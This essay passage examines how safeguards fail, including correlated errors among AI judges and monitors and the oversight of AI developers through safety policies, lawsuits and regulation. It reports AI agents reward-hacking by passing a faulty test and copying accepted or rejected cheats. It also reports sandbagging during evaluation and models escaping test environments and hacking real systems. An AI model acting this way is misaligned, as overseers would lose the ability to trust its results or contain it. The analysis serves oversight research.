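*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrected for accuracy in another way, building on an older measure of similarity. If two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results will match on 82 per cent. If the results actually match on 91 per cent, halfway between 82 and 100, the older measure gives a similarity of 0.5. The paper refined this measure by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the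 probability that each model assigns to every option.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in its band from other developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. If the trend continues, better monitors will miss fewer faults, but a larger share of the faults one monitor misses will also be missed by others.

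More recent models fit this pattern. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three developers, choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small models that anyone can download. The 0.56 is imprecise because each leading model made only about 30 errors, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

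### How many votes a panel is worth

If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine AI judges from seven model families, which decided whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding judges could not raise the total above 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges on similar tasks were also worth only about two votes.

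All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge and about 94 per cent for a simulated panel with independent errors. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge did better than the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that unanimous agreement on unfamiliar or ambiguous cases can be a reason for suspicion, and this result supports that warning.

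Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, but people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But Kohli also found about two effective votes in a task where judges chose the better of two responses, so the result doesn't depend entirely on ambiguous sentences.

### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues found that choosing a judge that isn't one of the models under test doesn't fully prevent bias. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions in two forms, multiple choice and free text. They used the multiple-choice results to measure how accurate each model was and how closely its mistakes resembled each judge's. Nine judges marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

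Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71 per cent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen 41. Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, so Goel and colleagues also controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks then fell from an average of 0.84 to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and was weakest for the larger judges. The experiment can't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

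A model used as a judge will mark a false answer as correct if it would give the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Less accurate models scored too high because the key repeated some of their mistakes, and more accurate ones scored too low because the key marked some of their correct answers wrong.

Uncertainty about hard questions may explain much of the evidence that AI judges prefer their own answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments of four earlier papers. On questions where the judge's own answer had been worse than its rival's, they replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model. The judges often still chose the poor answer over the better one. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured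 self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

Studies disagree about whether AI judges favour their own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that apparent self-preference in ten recent judges disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), however, all eight judges ranked their own medical answers higher than other judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. A model that holds a false medical belief would produce that result without recognising its own writing, because it would both give the false answer and approve of it. Hiding which model wrote the answer would not stop that error from getting past the monitor.

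### A different kind of judge

Two monitors that work in different ways might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, comparing two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Decision models give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The comparison used 5,003 assessments that people had also made, covering essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other writing.

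For each decision model, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 errors it made with the most confidence and checked whether the three language models gave the same wrong mark. Two harsh judges will often agree without sharing any particular mistake, because both give many low marks. To estimate how often the marks would match by chance, Rao and Callison-Burch also measured how often each language model gave that same wrong mark to other work that had received the same human mark on the same criterion.

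| Decision model | Language models repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

More expensive language models also repeated most of these errors. The samples are small, and many of the errors concern work that the human raters disagreed about. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that nobody wrote down for the judges. If so, better instructions could remove some of the shared errors. The two designs are also more alike than they look, because Perplexity built the Decider by retraining a language model. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data.

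### Rejecting correct work

If any one of several monitors can block a piece of work, false alarms add up. Three monitors that each wrongly reject 10 per cent of correct work will together reject about 27 per cent of it if their errors are independent, but only 10 per cent if they all make the same mistakes. Shared errors therefore reduce false alarms, but a single badly adjusted monitor can still block most of what it checks.

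Chen and colleagues studied this problem in 4,551 judgments by five language models. Each task asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, such as good French food in Nashville on a budget. The monitor saw customer reviews and a recommendation that was either correct or broke one requirement. When the recommendation broke a requirement, one of the reviews always revealed it. Some recommendations also came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly reached them. In the most elaborate version, the assistant claimed to have checked every requirement and then re-examined one.

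Chen and colleagues tested whether such claims made the monitors miss faults, and found that detection stayed above 99 per cent throughout. But three of the five monitors rejected much more correct work when the account was longer. This was partly because the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with labels.

| Correct work rejected | No labels, no account | No labels, longest account | Labels, no account | Labels, longest account |
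|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two models changed much less. Without labels, false rejections rose from 22 to 30 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26 to 37 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

Across all five, moving from no account to a detailed one cut missed faults from 1.4 per cent to zero and raised false rejections from 39 to 60 per cent. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half of all work is faulty, the detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed fault does at least 15 times as much harm as a false rejection. Most organisations have far fewer faults. If one piece of work in a hundred is faulty and the rates stay the same, a missed fault would have to do about 1,500 times as much harm.

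The worst monitor was also as confident when it wrongly rejected work as when it correctly accepted it, so its confidence would not have helped anyone find the mistakes. If a company sent everything through such a monitor, a change in how its AI systems describe their steps could cause the monitor to block most of their correct work, much as one CrowdStrike file stopped millions of computers. But the study used only 19 tasks of one kind, and the two steadier models came from the same developer. Newer models may also behave differently.

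### Cheating that spreads after a monitor rejects it

A monitor can correctly identify a fault and still fail to contain it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents not to write code tailored to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the answer the test expected.

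When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The check was supposed to keep bad code out, but other agents learned from its label that cheating worked. Merely telling agents that code passing the tests would be accepted also raised cheating, from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68, before they had seen anyone else's code.

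Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat, though it was nearly always marked as rejected. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. The label affects how readily agents copy a cheat, but even a rejected cheat contains code that passes a test they can't pass honestly.

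Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Three rounds after the first cheating appeared, 30 per cent of agents were cheating in networks without warnings, compared with 12 per cent in networks where honest agents gave warnings. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. When it came afterwards, 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

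Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. The spread of cheating therefore depends on the model and the task. Vaid did not test the obvious remedy of deleting rejected work from the shared record.

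### What imperfect monitors still add

Without AI monitors, nobody would check much of this work. Jev completed its assessments for Rao and Callison-Burch in 29 seconds, for about six cents. The three language models each took 14 to 105 minutes and cost roughly $2 to $20. A person spending one minute on each of the 5,003 assessments would need 83 hours. The monitors can also be very good at finding faults, as the restaurant tasks and Vaid's reviewer show.

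Monitors whose errors partly overlap still have different strengths. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested every group of two, three or four models from a pool of 30. In every group, at least one model correctly answered a question that the best model got wrong. But a majority vote beat the best model in only about 10 per cent of groups of three, because the other two often outvoted the one that was right. A company could make better use of these differences by sending disputed work to a person instead of taking a vote, although it would have to pay for more human review.

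### Testing the remedies

Using monitors from several developers is the simplest remedy, but it seems to help only a little. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on one set of questions and 2 on the other. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between models from the same one.

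Mixing strong and weak models made a larger difference. The errors of leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the 93.3 per cent that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved by themselves. On 300 harder comparisons about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0. Li and colleagues improved their panels by substituting less accurate judges for one or two of the most accurate, whose errors largely duplicated those of others. This raised one measure of diversity by 25 to 56 per cent but accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points.

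Kohli tried several more sophisticated ways of counting the judges' votes, including giving more weight to better judges. These closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the real panel and one whose judges made independent errors, even when the method could use the correct answers.

Checks that don't rely on a language model are more promising in principle. Gradient Institute recommends rule-based checks and human review alongside judges with different training. A program that recalculates a sum can be faulty, but there is no reason to expect it to share a language model's misconceptions. In the three-monitor example, a check that caught half of the faults in the blind spot would reduce misses from about 500 to 250 per 10,000, while adding seven monitors like the first three would prevent only one miss. Vaid's faulty test shows that rule-based checks need checking too, and Vaid recommends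 accepting code only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. These experiments do not measure how much a rule-based check's errors overlap with those of language models.

People can find faults that all the monitors miss by checking a random sample of approved work, if the sample is large enough. Suppose one piece of work in a hundred is faulty and the monitors miss 5 per cent of the faults. Only about 5 in every 10,000 approved pieces are then faulty, and someone who reads 100 of them at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding one. A 95 per cent chance would require reading about 6,000. Testing the monitors on 100 pieces of work with known faults takes much less work. They would miss about five, provided that the known faults resemble the real ones.

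Hossain and colleagues needed only about 100 examples with trusted labels to estimate which judges erred together, but their judges made many errors. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against correct answers, because a judge's bias depends on which model it is assessing. Statistical corrections can reduce the number of human labels needed, but Kohli cites a proof that they cannot reduce it by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses.

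## Oversight bodies for AI developers

Oversight bodies, such as regulators and outside auditors, check the companies that build AI models, while AI monitors check what the models produce. Nobody appears to have documented a case of such a body making a crisis worse. This is weak evidence that they are harmless, because most are new and few can order a company to do anything. Some of the rules they use or propose could still worsen a crisis by loosening at the wrong time or by affecting every user of a model at once.

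### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

For now, the leading AI developers write most of their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it could help someone with basic training create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI needs safeguards even during development, and it has promised to halt further development until it has specified them.

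The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

The reasoning is about marginal risk, meaning the harm that OpenAI's model adds to what is already possible. If a careless rival offers the same dangerous help, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm, because an attacker can use the rival's model. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of another change, which made it voluntary to test models for the ability to spread disinformation. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it still based its approach to the most serious risks on the framework.

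Suppose five developers each keep their safeguards at 10 on a strictness scale, and a sixth releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 4. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each of the five could drop to just above 4 if it judged that its own change added little risk. If each change adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a severe accident, each company might consider that small, but together the changes add about 5 points. The clause stops the five from falling below the careless developer's level, but that developer can set the level as low as it likes. A countercyclical capital buffer does the opposite, requiring banks to hold more capital during a boom.

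Anthropic's original promise was stricter. In 2023 the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic published a rewritten policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and in April it added that it might pause in situations the new commitments did not cover. The table gives the terms of the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A "highly capable" model crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, for example by helping to double the pace of AI progress.

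| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
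| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Any other situation | "Strongly consider" pausing, with no commitment to do so |

The last row includes a close race against at least one careless competitor, which is when competition is most intense and a firm promise to delay would matter most.

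Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Semafor cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. But earlier versions of the policy had already allowed the company to revise its commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones, so the rewrite was less of a reversal than it looked.

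Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can raise standards as well as loosen safeguards, because rivals copy practices that attract staff and customers. On 30 November 2026 he announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delay in training the next model, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes limits on the model's release and on employees' use of it.

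Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened that day. A company in a close race can therefore slow down without an immediate fall in its share price, though one morning's trading can't show how a longer delay would affect it. Johnson also reports that Amodei wanted to nudge other companies towards a larger halt and suggested that Anthropic would not simply let competitors pass it.

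### Coordination and the antitrust suit

A rule that applied to every developer would remove the main reason for loosening safety requirements. Suppose two rival developers could each fix a serious fault by waiting two months, and each values the fix at 5. A developer that waits loses 10 from the delay if its rival carries on, but only 2 if the rival also waits. Waiting alone would leave it 5 worse off overall, so neither waits. If both wait, each gains 3. But a developer that carried on while its rival waited might gain 8, so each has a reason to break an agreement to wait, and someone has to check that both keep it.

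Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that independent auditors and standards organisations could do this work on a voluntary basis until governments set up such a system.

Companies that try to coordinate by themselves may break competition law. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies made most of an illegal agreement in public on a single day. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes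 their subscriptions less valuable.

Each company is still free to slow down on its own, and a friendly reply to an essay is weak evidence of an agreement. But a safety motive may not protect companies that agree to slow down together from antitrust liability. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would endanger the public. Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so even a weak case may discourage cooperation.

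The suit could also weaken existing commitments. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety measures only if it has strong evidence about them, and OpenAI must confirm what a rival has done before relaxing its own requirements. If lawyers advise the companies to share less, Anthropic will have that evidence less often, and more situations will fall into the last row of the table. Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing what they find at each company.

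Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer argues that private deals are dangerous because they would leave safety to the companies' interests. This concern is reasonable because companies could agree on a low standard as easily as a high one. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. A law would bind every developer without requiring them to agree with each other.

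### Loosening supervision after a clean record

Some oversight starts strict and relaxes if nothing goes wrong. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

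This schedule should reveal common errors but not rare ones. The table assumes that the doctor recognises every serious error.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of at least one in the first 100 patients | Chance of at least one in the first 500 | Patients needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | About 30,000 |

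If the system makes a serious error once in 1,000 patients, it will probably treat its first 500 patients without one. If it then treated 50,000 people, about 50 would suffer such an error. The weekly samples would find the problem slowly, because a doctor who checks 50 of 1,000 prescriptions each week would see one of these errors about every 20 weeks.

The state also learns less about the AI from the first 100 patients than it may seem, because the doctor can correct a bad prescription before the patient receives it. If no patient is harmed, that shows the AI and the doctor are safe together. The state would learn more about the AI by counting how often the doctor changed its prescriptions. The AI first prescribes by itself for the next 400 patients. Even if it makes no serious errors with them, its true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 1 in 130.

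A doctor who reads only the AI's record would miss some harms, for instance if a patient forgot to mention an allergy. The record also covers only one version of the system and one group of patients. If Nolla updates the model or Utah allows new drugs, the earlier results may no longer apply, and it would be safer to start the count again. The FAA faced a similar limit when it relied on eight months of good results before returning certification work to Boeing.

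Utah's schedule still seems reasonable for acne treatments, because rare errors are likely to be mild and having doctors approve every prescription forever would remove much of the benefit. The same schedule would be harder to defend for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000 if the AI prescribed it wrongly. Regulators could base the number of reviewed cases on the harm they most want to rule out, and have doctors check more of the patients at highest risk.

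### One test for every developer

An oversight body may want to give every developer's models the same test so that it can compare them. Developers then have a reason to train their models to pass it, and any problem the test doesn't cover may appear in all of them.

Suppose there are ten ways to trick a model into giving dangerous help. If five developers use a shared test that covers six of them, and each developer fixes those six, the other four still work on every model. A given trick then has a 40 per cent chance of working on all five models, and the same chance of working on at least one. If each developer instead faces a different test that covers six tricks chosen at random, the chance that a given trick works on all five models falls to about 1 per cent, but the chance that it works on at least one rises to 92 per cent.

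Whether a shared test or different tests are better depends on the danger. An attacker who wants help with a weapon needs only one vulnerable model, so a shared test gives better protection. Different tests are better if people need a working model to fall back on, for example when hospitals must stop using one that leaks patients' records.

In 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed tests in its own policy with a requirement to argue that its models are well short of each dangerous threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. The change makes it harder to pass by training for one test, but also harder for outsiders to compare companies. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment.

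A model may also behave differently during testing, which OpenAI's framework calls sandbagging. The framework tells staff to find a test method that overcomes this, or else to assume the highest level of ability the model might be hiding.

Evaluators who work inside a company can look beyond any single test. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given three outside organisations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, access to its models similar to that of employees. If every developer used the same few evaluators, however, the whole industry would share those evaluators' blind spots. Blind spots could also become industry-wide if evaluators relied on the same AI systems as the companies, a risk that also worries financial supervisors. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence.

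Tests can also cause harm directly. In the summer of 2026, according to Johnson, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments that the companies ran themselves, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal. Outside evaluators would face the same danger and need to contain the models better than the companies did.

### Ordering a model off the market

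Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Officials may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

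The United States has no comparable general power. Johnson reports that Amodei wants new legislation to let a federal centre for AI standards decide when a pause is warranted. The Federal Trade Commission has made some companies delete models built with improperly obtained data, but only in individual cases. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but it does not let the state order them to withdraw a model.

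Developers can revise the framework they publish under the California law if they give reasons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the California and EU rules, is separate from its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Loosening the Preparedness Framework would therefore not automatically change what OpenAI has promised under those rules.

Regulators have interrupted AI services, mainly over privacy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ChatGPT block and then recovered. More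 Italians also began using tools to bypass censorship. Users adapted quickly, but far fewer businesses depended on AI in 2023 than do now.

The best-known suspensions of 2026 were voluntary. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its AI agents had escaped a secure test environment. This pause and Anthropic's delay in November both stopped work on new models, while customers kept access to the ones they already used.

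Taking away a model that people rely on would be more disruptive. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that when the company retires a model, it names a replacement, sets a date and emails affected customers. Requests to the old model fail after that date. A sudden order would cause the same failures without giving customers time to prepare.

Suppose three developers handle 50, 30 and 20 per cent of an industry's requests, and each could handle a fifth more. If a regulator withdraws the largest developer's model overnight, the other two can take on only 10 of the missing 50 percentage points. The remaining 40 go unanswered or, if customers all switch at once, overload the other two developers, much as traffic from failed servers did in the Microsoft 365 outage. Any companies using the withdrawn model to find security flaws or monitor other AI systems would lose those checks too.

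A sudden order may still be right if, for example, attackers are using the model to shut down hospitals and each hour of delay could kill people. For a less urgent fault, a regulator could block only the dangerous functions or let customers return to an older version without the fault. Cloudflare's plan to keep its last working file follows the same principle. Regulators would have to prepare by requiring developers to keep an older model ready and by finding out which essential services have no substitute.

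### Weak and late oversight

The strongest objection to worrying about excessive oversight of AI companies is that they currently face so little. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

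Many experts think Anthropic, which often calls for regulation, is itself taking too much risk. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement criticising the company as it went public in November. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, led the statement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", though he agrees with Amodei that federal rules should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

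Oversight may also come too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said that its newest model had probably not met the threshold by itself. If METR's suspicion is correct, Anthropic took almost four months to recognise the change.

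OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself could cause a similar delay. One of its two tests is whether a model produces a new generation of AI in about four weeks, a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If OpenAI needed three months to confirm this, about three new generations would appear before it had to halt. The other test, whether an AI agent is better at research than any human scientist, might give an earlier warning.

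Outsiders who review a company's decisions usually can't block them. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another company official decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers then have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic describes the process as an experiment. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

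On present evidence, too little intervention looks like the larger danger. Models have already escaped from test environments under weak oversight. The harm from a badly timed order or a shared test remains mostly hypothetical. A weak oversight body can also do harm if people trust it too much. Friedman and Schwartz believed that the large banks trusted the Fed too much when they left rescues to it. The White House accord could delay stronger rules if legislators treat it as sufficient. So far it may be having the opposite effect, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the commitments binding.

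## What the cases share and where they differ

Researchers could study the older safeguards through inquiries and statistics, but AI monitors and the bodies that oversee AI developers have not yet caused a documented crisis. The table compares them all and lists levees separately from Wivenhoe Dam because the two do harm in different ways.

| Case | What the safeguard did | Mechanism | Baseline on which it added harm | Evidence | Later repair |
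|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, 1930 | St. Louis Fed restricted lending in a panic | Sound banks ran out of cash | The Atlanta Fed's policy | Strong for one state in one winter | Freer lending from July 1931 |
| Basel II in Germany, 2008 | Raised capital requirements as borrowers weakened | Banks cut lending together | Fixed risk weights | Strong for loans, weak for the whole economy | Countercyclical buffer |
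| Chinese circuit breaker, 2016 | Stopped trading after falls of 5% and 7% | Investors sold early to avoid the halt | No circuit breaker | Moderate, from four trading days | China suspended the rule |
| Wivenhoe Dam, 2011 | Kept releases low, then opened the gates wide | Water filled the flood space too early | Larger early releases | Moderate, from simulations | New release strategy |
| Levees | Kept out smaller floods | People built behind them | No levee, in the largest floods | Good on extra building, weak on total losses | Land-use rules and warnings |
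| Chernobyl, 1986 | Sent control rods into the core | Graphite raised reactivity at the bottom | Better-designed rods | Strong, though the start of the surge is disputed | New rods and higher margins |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Lowered the nose repeatedly | Software trusted one false reading | The same flights without MCAS | Strong | Comparison of two sensors |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Disconnected plants at high voltage | Each trip raised the voltage elsewhere | Trips at a higher voltage, after a delay | Strong on the spread, weaker on single trips | Renewable plants help control voltage |
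| CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, 2024–25 | Distributed a faulty file | Many systems relied on the same file | Staged release, or no such software that day | Very strong | Staged release |
| AI monitors | Approve faulty work or reject correct work | Models share errors | Independent monitors, or the reviewers they replace | Strong in tests, none from a crisis | Mixed panels and other checks, on trial |
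| AI oversight bodies | May loosen rules or withdraw a model suddenly | Competition, or dependence on one model | Firmer rules, or a gradual withdrawal | No documented case | None yet |

The baseline for comparison matters most in deciding what to do about a safeguard. The two aircraft that crashed would have been safer without MCAS, and most CrowdStrike customers would have been better off that morning without its software. Wivenhoe's gates and the Spanish power plants' relays did harm only compared with better operation or settings. Even the evidence against CrowdStrike covers only one event, and anyone considering removing its software would have to weigh the harm from that event against all the attacks the software has blocked.

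### Five mechanisms, with some overlap

The Fed raised interest rates while banks were failing, and Basel II raised capital requirements while companies were weakening, so both reinforced a downturn that was already under way. OpenAI's option to relax its safeguards after a careless rival's release could similarly add to an existing risk, although it responds to competition instead of a recession.

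Some safeguards protect one part of a system by shifting the strain to others. Power plants that tripped left a higher voltage for those still running, and the St. Louis Fed's demand for double collateral protected its own loans but drained banks of assets they needed. Basel II also shifts the strain when banks cut lending to meet its capital requirements. Doing so can still be the right choice, as it was at Wivenhoe once the dam itself was at risk.

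Chernobyl's control rods and Spain's load shedding made matters worse because conditions had moved outside the range engineers had designed or tested them for. MCAS fits this group less neatly. It responded as designed to a high angle-of-attack reading, but the reading was false, and Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with all the effects of a faulty sensor at once.

Levees encourage people to build on flood plains, and large banks may have stopped rescuing small ones because the Fed existed. The Chinese circuit breaker also changed people's behaviour, but within minutes instead of decades, and it hastened a trading halt instead of exposing more people to a rare disaster.

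The computers of CrowdStrike's customers all failed at once because they had the same faulty file, which CrowdStrike withdrew within hours. AI monitors can also fail together if several companies' models have separately learned the same misconceptions. These are harder to remove because there is no single file to withdraw.

Wivenhoe's low releases before 10 January 2011 fit none of these groups. The engineers used up storage that they needed later, which is a timing problem like the one in Friedman's variance condition.

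### Harm by action and by inaction

A safeguard that does nothing leaves people no worse off than having none, unless they have come to rely on it. The St. Louis Fed's refusal to lend could therefore have left Mississippi worse off than having no Fed only if other lenders had lent less because the Fed existed. The evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that lending would have helped. But a safeguard that acts, for example by lowering an aircraft's nose, can do harm even if no one relies on it.

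Harm from action is also easier to prove than harm from inaction. A flight recorder shows when MCAS moved the stabiliser, and each crash followed within minutes. At Wivenhoe, lawyers argued for years about whether the dam's operators should have released water earlier. Lists of failed safeguards therefore probably include too few failures to act. These can be just as deadly, as when Libyan officials left Derna's dams without maintenance for years, or when the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash.

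### What a list of failures leaves out

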